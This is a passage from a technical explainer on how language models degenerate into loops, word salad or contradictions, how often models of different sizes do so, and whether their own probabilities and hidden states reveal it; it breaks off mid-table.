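# Whether small and large language models differ in recognising that their own output has become nonsense, and how to test it

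## How a model's text turns into nonsense, and what recognising it would mean

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. The text usually reads as ordinary prose, but sometimes it turns into nonsense. The model may repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit, string words together without grammar, or write a fluent page whose second half contradicts the first. Researchers have studied how often this happens much more directly than whether a model can recognise it in its own writing, or whether large models recognise it better than small ones.

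Size here means the number of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute every prediction. Developers publish this count for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but mostly keep it secret for commercial ones. Most comparisons by size therefore use open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, which are not today's strongest systems.

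### How a model writes

Software first cuts the text into tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from it, the program appends that token to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next prediction. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

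$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To make each prediction, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes information about the text up to that token. Users never see hidden states, but anyone who has the model's parameters can record them.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes in its glossary that a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Two models with the same parameter count can have very different post-training, which complicates any comparison by size.

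The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw. If $u_l$ is the score of token $l$ and $t$ is the temperature, then

$$p(l)=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_k/t)}$$

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the" and the next token can only be "stove", "table" or "roof", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, "stove" rises to 87 percent and "roof" falls below 2. At 2, the model picks "roof" almost one time in five. Temperature 0 is the usual name for greedy decoding.

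A strange draw stays in the text, so after "roof" the model has to continue a story about a kettle on a roof. A few more draws like that leave it with an input unlike anything in its training. Such draws are always possible because the conversion from scores to probabilities never yields an exact zero. Every possible sequence of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *MIXCE*).

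Language models can produce nonsense at both low and high temperatures. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) named this problem "degeneration", meaning output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. The paper tested GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, so its numbers are now dated. Given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over when the most probable continuation was searched for, and produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle when sampling was unrestricted.

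Models newer than GPT-2 show the same pattern. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All the models looped at low temperature. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study that used a language model to estimate demand for nappies, reports erratic and nonsensical answers at temperatures above 1.8. According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping in that commercial model too. Outsiders can no longer always change the temperature, because Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says that this later model ignores any value a developer sets.

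### Three kinds of nonsense

Nonsense here means text that repeats without adding anything, is scrambled, or has no single consistent reading. As an example, a user has asked for a lentil soup recipe.

A loop might run: "Rinse the lentils. Add them to the pot and stir. Add them to the pot and stir. Add them to the pot and stir." Each sentence is fine, and only the repetition is wrong. The wording can also change from one repetition to the next. Pipis and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, that kept re-deriving one fact about a letter-pairing puzzle before it collapsed into repeating a single statement. On another problem, the model repeatedly made the same mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again. A program that searches for identical strings may miss loops whose wording changes, so Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, compared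 passages by similarity of meaning. They use the term "word salad", which suggests jumbled words, but nearly everything they describe is looping.

A high sampling temperature tends to produce scrambled text, such as "Rinse the lentils under violet Tuesday, carrot of the seldom pot, fetch a stirring was." The grammar and meaning break down together, and any reader notices within a line.

The third kind is harder to catch. A model may write "This recipe contains no dairy" and, six steps later, "Now stir in the cream you set aside." Each sentence follows from its neighbours, so psychologists of reading would say that the text has local coherence but lacks global coherence. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) defines incoherence as the point where no single consistent interpretation of a text remains possible, and its title character is an example.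 The boundary is not sharp, because a later sentence can sometimes resolve the contradiction, for example by explaining that Mary has given up being a vegetarian or that the cream is made from oats.

False statements and off-topic text are easy to confuse with these faults, but both can make perfect sense. "Lentils are a root vegetable" is false, but a reader has to know something about lentils to object to it. A competent paragraph on bicycle repair, given in answer to the soup question, is off topic but still makes sense. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers mark errors in news-style paragraphs, using separate labels for redundant, self-contradicting, incoherent and off-prompt text, and further labels for factual errors, such as a sentence that calls Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan.

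When comparing models of different sizes, a low count of one kind of nonsense can simply result from a high count of another. Among the now outdated models that Dou and colleagues tested, the smallest, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), contradicted itself less than most of the others. They suggest that its text was so incoherent and off topic that it rarely made a clear point it could then contradict.

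### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Three quantities describe how a text looks from the standpoint of the model's own predictions. The surprisal of a token measures how improbable the model found it:

$$s(x_i)=-\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the value climbs as the probability shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a passage of $n$ tokens:

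$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i)\right)$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally probable tokens. Three tokens from the middle of a loop might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which give a perplexity of about 1.06. Three tokens from scrambled text, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.005, give a perplexity of about 215.

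Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, before the decoding rule has picked one:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\ln P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With four equally probable candidates, the entropy is 1.39. If one candidate has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17. Entropy is the average surprisal, but the surprisal of a single draw can be far from that average. If one of the 0.01 tokens is drawn in the second case, its surprisal is 4.6.

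No single cut-off on perplexity can catch all nonsense, because repetitive loops score far below normal text and incoherent text scores above it. Using GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human writing, 1.50 for the model's own greedy output, which was mostly loops, and 22.73 for its unrestricted samples. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, found the same order with a newer model, Falcon3-10B. They had GPT-4o write both normal and deliberately bad answers to twenty questions, then measured the perplexity of each group under Falcon3. Normal answers averaged 10.79 and repetitive ones 1.25, since each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to the next. Incoherent answers averaged 13.24, only slightly above the normal ones in this experiment.

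### What "recognising" can mean

Three quite different observations could lead someone to report that the model had recognised that the soup recipe was stuck on "Add them to the pot and stir".

One form of recognition is an internal signal, a measurable trace of the nonsense in the model's probabilities or hidden states. To look for it, a researcher records hidden states while the model writes and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off them, to tell looping passages from normal ones. The probe may work well even while the model keeps repeating itself. Xie and colleagues report roughly this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. At temperature 0, their classifier identified looping passages with about 90 percent accuracy or better, and the model mostly stayed in a loop once it had entered one. They call such models "self-aware".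 That seems too strong, because the researchers supplied the labels and trained the classifier, and its success does not establish that the model used the information.

Another form of recognition is a stated judgment, the answer the model gives when someone asks whether a text is coherent. If a user interrupts the recipe to ask whether anything is wrong with it, the model might reply that one step keeps repeating. It may have worked this out only when asked, with no sign of the problem in its hidden states while it was writing. The reply may also have nothing to do with the recipe, since post-training could have taught the model to apologise whenever a user sounds doubtful. Such a model would find fault with a flawless recipe too, so a test of stated judgments needs coherent texts as well as broken ones. Even a correct judgment doesn't guarantee a better recipe, because the model can start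 repeating the sentence "I seem to be repeating myself" instead.

Recovery means that the model stops the nonsense by itself and returns to the task, as when the recipe moves on to "Simmer for twenty minutes". This can happen by chance, without the model recognising anything. Suppose that at the start of each repetition the token "Add" has a probability of 0.95 and every other token leads out of the loop. Over twenty repetitions the chance of at least one exit is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. (In real loops the repeated token tends to become more probable as the loop goes on, so the true figure would be lower.) *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) offers the same explanation for its finding that endless loops were more common at temperature 0: greedy decoding cannot leave a repetition once it is the most probable continuation, whereas random sampling can.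 A difference in recovery between a small and a large model could therefore come from how probable the repeated text is in each, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

### Any text, or the model's own

Judging whether a text is nonsense, whoever wrote it, is a reading task. De Langis and colleagues tested this with short stories that psychologists had written for experiments on human readers, plus a few new ones drafted with Claude. None of the six models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, was judging its own writing.

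A large model that recognises loops in its own text may simply read well enough to recognise them in any text, so a good score does not show that it has a special ability to recognise its own nonsense. To test for that ability, an experimenter has to show the same text to other models that read equally well and see whether the model that wrote it does better. It should do better only if models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outsider could not get as reliably from the same text with the same amount of computation.

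Models of different sizes also produce different mixes of nonsense, which makes their scores hard to compare. If a small model is asked about its crude loops and a large one about a contradiction spread over three pages, the large model has the harder task, and a lower score would be little evidence that it is worse at recognising nonsense.

One way around this is to give every model the same broken text as if that model had written it. In this technique, called prefill, an experimenter places the text in the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. It works because each token a model writes becomes ordinary input at the next step. Open models allow prefill, but some leading commercial models no longer do. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove prefilled turns, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that a request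 containing one returns an error.

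## How often, and in what form, models of different sizes break down

In most available counts, small models break down more often than large ones. The gap varies widely with the task, the temperature and each model's training. Nearly all of the counts concern loops, because loops are easy for a program to find.

### Loops on contest mathematics

The most direct comparison by size also comes from Pipis and colleagues' tests on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The researchers collected 20 responses per problem from each of nine models at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen looped in 76 percent of its responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49 percent at 7 billion and 37 percent at 32 billion. OpenThinker3 looped in 30 percent at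 1.5 billion parameters and 10 percent at 7 billion.

Developers made both families by distillation, training a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". OpenThinker3's teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4 percent of its responses. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the students must have learned something wrongly.

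Size alone does not explain how often models loop. QwQ-32B and the largest DeepSeek distillation have the same number of parameters, but their looping rates were 4 and 37 percent, respectively. Post-training also matters. The ordinary assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 that Pipis and colleagues tested looped very little, while reasoning models from the same families looped a lot. The researchers think this is because reasoning transcripts are full of restatements and fresh starts, which train a model to return to an earlier point.

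The rates also depend on how a loop is defined. Requiring 60 repeats instead of 20 lowers the rate from 37 to 22 percent for the 32-billion distillation, but only from 76 to 72 percent for the 1.5-billion one. Under a much looser rule (10 tokens, 10 times), QwQ-32B's rate rises to 49 percent, though nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution needed several times. The models within each family ranked in the same order under every rule. The count still misses loops whose wording changes, but Xie and colleagues' classifier may catch them.

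Most of the models looped more on problems that were hard for them. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51 percent of the time on the hardest problems and 13 percent on the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems, because they reached an answer more often on those. After finding the answer, they often wrote that they would now present it in plain text, then repeated that statement until they ran out of tokens.

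### Why a weaker learner repeats itself

Pipis and colleagues offer two explanations, and both start from errors in what the student has learned.

One concerns steps that are hard to learn. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of problem, and each kind $i$ has its own correct next step, $a_i$. The teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$ it does something easy that is always available, such as restating the problem; call this $a_0$. Now take a student that cannot tell the $n$ kinds of problem apart. It has to use a single set of probabilities, $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$, for all of them, and training favours the set with the lowest average surprisal on the teacher's choices:

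$$L=-p\ln q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the minimum:

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n$$

The student does best by averaging the teacher's behaviour over all kinds of problem. The easy step keeps its full probability because the teacher uses it for every kind. Each hard step is correct for only one in $n$ kinds, so its probability is divided by $n$.

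Suppose $p=0.3$ and $n=5$. The teacher gives 0.70 to the correct step and 0.30 to restating the problem, so greedy decoding always moves the teacher forward. The student gives 0.30 to restating and $0.70/5=0.14$ to each of the five hard steps. Those five steps still total 0.70, but restating is now the most probable single step, so greedy decoding restates the problem, returns to the same point, and restates it again. If $n$ were 2, each hard step would get 0.35 and the student would move on, though half the time in the wrong direction. At this value of $p$, the loop appears once $n$ reaches 3. Sampling at temperature 1 gets the student out of the loop quickly, but it picks the correct step only 14 percent of the time, so a higher temperature hides the student's inability to identify the correct step but does not fix it.

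The proposition doesn't mention size, and a student might confuse the steps either because it has too few parameters or because training failed to find a solution it could have represented. To isolate size, the researchers trained three small models from scratch on a toy task, which was to find the one path, out of five leading from a hub, that ends at a given goal. In the training examples, the walk moved forward with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature 0, the model with 85 million parameters never looped. The one with 14.2 million went back from the hub to the start about 10 times per walk, and the one with 7.1 million about 53 times. All three had the same task and training settings, which can't be said of released models, so this is the best evidence that having too few parameters can cause loops by itself. The two smaller models also gave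 the jump back more probability than the 0.3 in their training data (on average 0.36 and 0.53, counting each walk equally). The proposition doesn't predict this, and the researchers leave it largely unexplained.

Their other explanation does not depend on a hard step. In a second version of the toy task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.20. A real model might give one path 0.22 and the others slightly less. This error is tiny, but the same path tends to remain the most likely at the next visit to the start, so greedy decoding takes the same wrong path again. With greedy decoding, the 85-million-parameter model took its most-used path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent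 at temperatures above zero. Its top choice was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits, and its second choice on 60 percent. Greedy decoding never took the second choice, so the model was not merely copying its earlier moves.

The toy task also suggests why a loop becomes more probable as it goes on. When one training example in a thousand was a deliberate loop between start and hub, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1 during a walk. Pretraining text also contains some long repetitions, which may have the same effect in real models.

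### Handing the student's text to its teacher

Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot map toy graphs precisely onto contest mathematics, but they looked for the same pattern in two real loops by OpenThinker3-1.5B. They cut the text just before each loop and let either OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, or its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there.

On the letter-pairing problem, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped again. None of the teacher's five did, although some missed a case and got the wrong answer. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check each one for at least one of the insights that the solution needs. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

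The other problem asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, made a mistake that forced the last digit to be zero. It wrote that this could not be right, but then repeated the same derivation several more times. Starting from that contradiction, the teacher found and fixed the mistake in all five greedy continuations. The student looped two or three more times before it identified the error, and then fell into another loop. At temperature 0.7, all 50 sampled continuations from the teacher got past the contradiction, compared with 19 of 50 from the student.

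The researchers repeated the test at that later loop, where the student was listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. This time, every greedy continuation from the teacher got stuck too. The teacher was continuing a long text that was already repetitive, which may have made it more likely to repeat itself too. At temperature 0.7, the teacher still made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with the student's 10.

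The handover is a form of prefill, so the difference between the two models cannot come from the text. However, the handover covers only two problems and one pair of models, which differ in training as well as size. It also measures recovery, which may not require recognition. On the letter problem, QwQ-32B may have escaped only because it gave a higher probability to a useful next step, without recognising that anything was wrong with the text. The digits problem is better evidence of recognition, because there the teacher identified the error.

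### Counts from other tasks

Outside mathematics the trend is similar, but breakdowns are much rarer. Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, gave prompts from seven collections of questions and coding tasks to 13 open assistant models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, ten times each. For 956 of the roughly 130,000 pairs of prompt and model, or about 0.7 percent, at least one of the ten answers broke down. Llama-1B accounted for over 40 percent of these cases and broke down on about 4 percent of its prompts. Smaller models were generally more prone to breakdowns than larger ones in the same family, but two fairly small models, Ministral-8B and Gemma-12B, had none.

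Perez-Ramirez and colleagues detected breakdowns by length. They flagged a set of ten answers if one reached the cap of 15,000 tokens, or if the lengths varied widely and one answer exceeded 8,500 tokens. This method misses a model that contradicts itself in a 300-token answer.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) used a similar measure on a harder task. The models read business documents totalling 32,000 to 200,000 tokens and answered questions about them, and the paper counted any answer that hit the output limit as "coherence loss". On questions that combine several documents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct hit the limit in 0.3 percent of answers at the shortest length and 37 percent at the longest. At that length, the rate was 15.9 percent for Qwen3-30B, 3.5 percent for Qwen3-235B and zero for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

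Roig concludes that smaller models lose coherence more often, which seems right as a tendency but has exceptions. Qwen3-Next-80B produced runaway output in 13.3 percent of answers at 200,000 tokens, hardly better than the 30-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3 billion of their parameters for any one token, so their total size overstates the computation behind each prediction. That doesn't explain the Llama models, whose rates at 128,000 tokens rise from 6 percent at 1 billion parameters to 13.9 percent at 8 billion, then fall below 1 percent for the 70- and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1. The 1-billion model got almost none of these questions right, and it may have given short wrong answers instead of attempting the long ones that turn into loops.

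The main evidence against a size trend comes from Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*. They wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes, and report no significant correlation between looping and scale. They distinguish statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits. Separating the two changes the picture:

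| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

Statement loops become less common as models get larger in both families, but in Qwen3 a rise in numerical loops offsets this decline. The rise may occur because larger models more often try to write out the whole calculation, rather than because they get stuck more easily, but this is a guess. Differences between families also partly explain the lack of an overall correlation: at 7 or 8 billion parameters, the totals for reasoning models range from 15 to 62 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models from 2025 whose sizes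 are undisclosed, looped on about 5 to 7 percent of the problems, nearly always in digits.

Looping rates from different papers should not be compared directly. Pipis and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation looped in 49 percent of AIME responses at temperature 0. Duan and colleagues, who used other decoding settings and another definition of a loop, found a rate of 6.7 percent for the same model on the 2025 AIME.

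Model families also differ in what they repeat. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models neutral openings such as "Actually," without the usual formatting that casts the model as an assistant. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and made up at least 5 percent of the output. This happened in 6.8 percent of texts overall, 1.9 percent for DeepSeek models and 10.3 percent for Qwen models. Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters and often contained polite closings, frequently with emojis. Those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models averaged 42 characters, and much of the repeated text was formatting, such as empty code blocks. In more than 96 percent of cases the repetition continued to the length limit, even at temperature 1. These results are reported by family,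 so they are of little help in comparing sizes, but they suggest that a test built on one family's loops may not work on another's.

### From repetition to invention

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), an older study, gives the most explicit account of how the type of failure changes with model size. It asked models for more facts than exist, for example by starting a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, so that they would run out of correct answers. The cleanest comparison used Pythia, a family of eight models of up to 12 billion parameters with the same training data. The small ones mostly repeated earlier items, and the larger ones increasingly made up new ones. When the prompt no longer demanded 25 items, the larger models still repeated fewer items on average than the smaller ones (9.7 against 16.4) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9). Longer pretraining and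 instruction tuning also generally shifted failures from repetition to invention.

Ivgi and colleagues describe the full order as repetition, then degenerate text, then hallucination. They use "degenerate text" to mean near-repetition, such as the same sentence with a different name, not scrambled words. This middle stage has the weakest support because their counts by model size cover only repeated and invented facts. Hallucinations are fluent factual errors, so they are not nonsense in the sense used here. If this account is right, larger models produce less nonsense partly because their errors are fluent.

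The order also reverses within a single answer. Pythia-12B typically listed correct items, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself, so a larger model can still fall into repetition, the cruder failure, when its answer is longer.

Later results support the decline in repetition with model size better than the rise in invention. Pipis and colleagues and Roig both found fewer runaway texts in larger models, and Duan and colleagues found fewer statement loops, though not fewer numerical ones. But when Roig asked about people and details that did not exist in the documents, larger Llama 3.1 models invented answers less often. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the rate was 62.5 percent at 8 billion parameters, 39.8 percent at 70 billion and 21.6 percent at 405 billion. In Qwen3, the 4-billion and 235-billion models had about the same rate. The tasks differ, since these models had documents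 to check and could answer "Unknown", whereas a list with 25 numbered places encourages a model to make up entries. It would still be unsafe to assume that today's larger models produce fewer loops but more made-up facts, as the larger Pythia models did.

The trade-off does reappear when the temperature changes. Ivgi and colleagues found that higher sampling temperatures reduced repetition but increased hallucination. Roig saw something comparable in GLM-4.6, which did badly with 200,000 tokens of documents. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 cut runaway answers from 184 to 4, but accuracy fell from 37 to 27 percent.

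The nonsense that larger models still produce is plausibly subtler, which fits the decline in sentence-level loops. But none of these studies measures this directly, and none compares how many contradictions models of different sizes make over a long text.

### Comparing models on their own failures

Suppose a researcher collects the broken texts that a small and a large model produce, and asks each model whether its own texts make sense. Both models detect 90 percent of crude loops and 30 percent of long-range contradictions. If nine in ten of the small model's failures are loops and the rest are contradictions, it detects $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=84$ percent of its own nonsense. If only three in ten of the large model's failures are loops, it detects $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.3=48$ percent. The small model looks far better at recognising its own nonsense, although the two models are equally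 good at detecting each kind of failure.

Broken texts are also harder to collect from the larger model. At the AIME rates, getting 200 loops would take about 670 responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B and 5,000 from QwQ-32B. Giving the larger model harder problems could produce more failures, but its broken texts would then be about harder mathematics and harder for any reader to judge. Lowering the temperature would produce mostly loops and few of the subtler failures. The handover test avoids much of these problems by giving both models the same text. Having every model judge every other model's failures as well as its own would avoid more of them.

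## What the model's own probabilities reveal

The test for nonsense that needs the least extra computation uses probabilities the model has already produced. Software averages a passage's surprisal and flags the passage if the average is above some cut-off. Scrambled text gets a high average because a model trained mostly on sensible text assigns it a low probability, but text that repeats in a loop gets some of the lowest averages.

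### One cut-off, two kinds of nonsense

The table gives invented probabilities for three five-token passages from a soup recipe. In the looping case, the same instruction has already appeared several times in the recipe.

| Passage | Token probabilities | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: "Simmer for twenty minutes." | 0.10, 0.60, 0.25, 0.95, 0.40 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Looping: "Stir the pot well." | 0.90, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
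| Scrambled: "Simmer violet the seldom Tuesday" | 0.10, 0.0001, 0.02, 0.0005, 0.001 | 5.99 | 398 |

A cut-off of 3 flags the scrambled passage but not the loop or the sound sentence. Lowering it does not help, because any cut-off low enough to flag the loop also flags the sound sentence. If the software ranks the passages from best to worst, it puts the loop first. A contradiction can also go unflagged, since it may make only one word improbable (such as "cream" in a dairy-free recipe), and averaging over all the words reduces that word's effect on the score.

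### Each repetition makes the next more probable

To measure how repetition changes a model's probabilities, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Let $x_{n,l}$ be token $l$ in repetition $n$ of a sentence with $L$ tokens, where $n=0$ is the original, and let $P_{n,l}$ be the probability of that token given everything before it. Two of their measures are the average token probability and the share of tokens that have become more probable than they were at first:

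$$\mathrm{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{n,l},\qquad \mathrm{IP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[P_{n,l}>P_{0,l}\right]$$

After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of tokens had become more probable, whether the text was a sentence from a book, a sentence from Wikipedia or a string of random words. Both measures kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. The share of tokens that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice followed the same pattern, so greedy decoding would increasingly continue the loop. The rise was faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding tends to write. Human writers hardly ever repeat a whole sentence straight away, and the rate in the model's training corpus was about 0.02 percent.

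Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, tested the effect in OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. After ten repetitions, every model gave the repeated sentences a much higher probability. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even strings of random tokens reached probabilities near 1, whereas Xu and colleagues' model had reinforced such strings less than real sentences.

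Yan and colleagues then kept just two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced all the others at each repetition. If the two were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. If other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2. The effect grew markedly with size across the four LLaMA models, particularly for separated tokens. The researchers attribute the effect to a pattern in ordinary text, where a word is more likely to appear again the more often it has appeared. They confirmed this pattern in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and suggest that larger models learn it better. Learning the pattern helps a model follow the format of examples in a prompt.

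On this evidence, a larger model's probabilities are no more useful for detecting a loop than a smaller model's, and they may even make repetition look more normal. Larger models may still loop less often, since reinforcement matters only after some text has been repeated.

In both studies the researchers supplied the repeated text. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) looked for the effect in text that GPT2-XL, another early model, wrote itself. Under greedy decoding, about 38 percent of its four-token sequences were repeats that had become more probable since their previous appearance. With a sampling rule that excludes only the least probable tokens, the figure was below 2 percent.

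Results from newer reasoning models agree, although they come from a handful of examples. Pipis and colleagues plotted the highest next-token probability at every step of OpenThinker3-1.5B's two looping answers, on the letter-pairing and digits problems. The probabilities looked fairly ordinary when the final loop began, then rose towards 1 as it continued. Duan and colleagues found a more abrupt change in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where entropy dropped towards zero as soon as the loop started.

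How a loop starts may explain some of this difference. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters continue 16,000 sentence openings by greedy decoding, and 82 percent of the continuations became repetitive. They then took each repeated sequence out of its original context and placed it twice in a fresh prompt, which led the model to produce the same loop. The model gave the loop a high probability from the start after the natural opening, but after the artificial prompt it began with low probabilities and high entropy, and its probabilities rose to a high level within a few cycles.

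Training can weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, using a penalty to make each repetition less probable than the one before. The model then repeated itself less, and its perplexity on normal text did not get worse. The training data also matters. In Pipis and colleagues' toy task, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 when the data contained no deliberate loops. Two models of the same size could therefore assign very different surprisals to the same loop because of what they were trained on.

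### Treating high confidence as a warning

Loops have unusually low surprisal, so one could reverse the test and flag text that is too probable. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* on Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of 3,630 prompts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to help locate the first token of each loop. Reviewers then checked the test cases by hand.

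Two of their detectors averaged entropy or surprisal over the most recent tokens and raised an alarm when the average fell too low. The researchers set each cut-off on separate validation data so that at most 5 percent of normal answers would trigger an alarm. Neither detector gave a warning before the loop much more often than randomly placed alarms did. Four other simple rules, based on the answer's length or the number of repeated tokens, did no better. This is the result to expect from self-reinforcement, because high confidence caused by repetition would come too late to give a warning. Low surprisal may still help identify a loop already under way.

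The usual way of scoring detectors does not show this problem. De Negri and colleagues found that a rule which only checks whether an answer has hit the length limit separates looping answers from normal ones almost perfectly, but it flags an answer only after the model has used up all its tokens.

A detector of this kind would also raise false alarms, since a lot of good text is highly predictable. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia extracts on four specialised subjects. They collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Of the 4,701 runs, 41 percent appeared word for word in the training data. Some were memorised passages, and others were stock text such as licence terms and web page code.

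The number of runs also depended heavily on model size. On the genetics prompts, Pythia produced 8,528 runs at 70 million parameters and 1,337 at 6.9 billion. Wuhrmann and colleagues do not report how many of these runs belonged to loops, so real breakdowns may account for part of the difference. Even so, a single cut-off for all sizes would flag the small model's text far more often. Temperature had a similarly large effect. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the 6.9-billion-parameter model's count to 8,787. A fair comparison would need a separate cut-off for each model and temperature.

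High perplexity is also an unreliable sign of nonsense. Wuhrmann and colleagues rescored the runs without the preceding text, and even those with the highest perplexity made sense. Removing the context makes this a harsher test than scoring a whole answer, but it shows how easily an unusual phrase can look like nonsense.

### Which measures catch which faults

Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare several measures by the kinds of degeneration they can detect. They count blandness as degeneration, although bland text can make sense. In the table, "untested" means that a measure might work but nobody has confirmed it.

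| Measure | What it examines | Repetition | Incoherence | Blandness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
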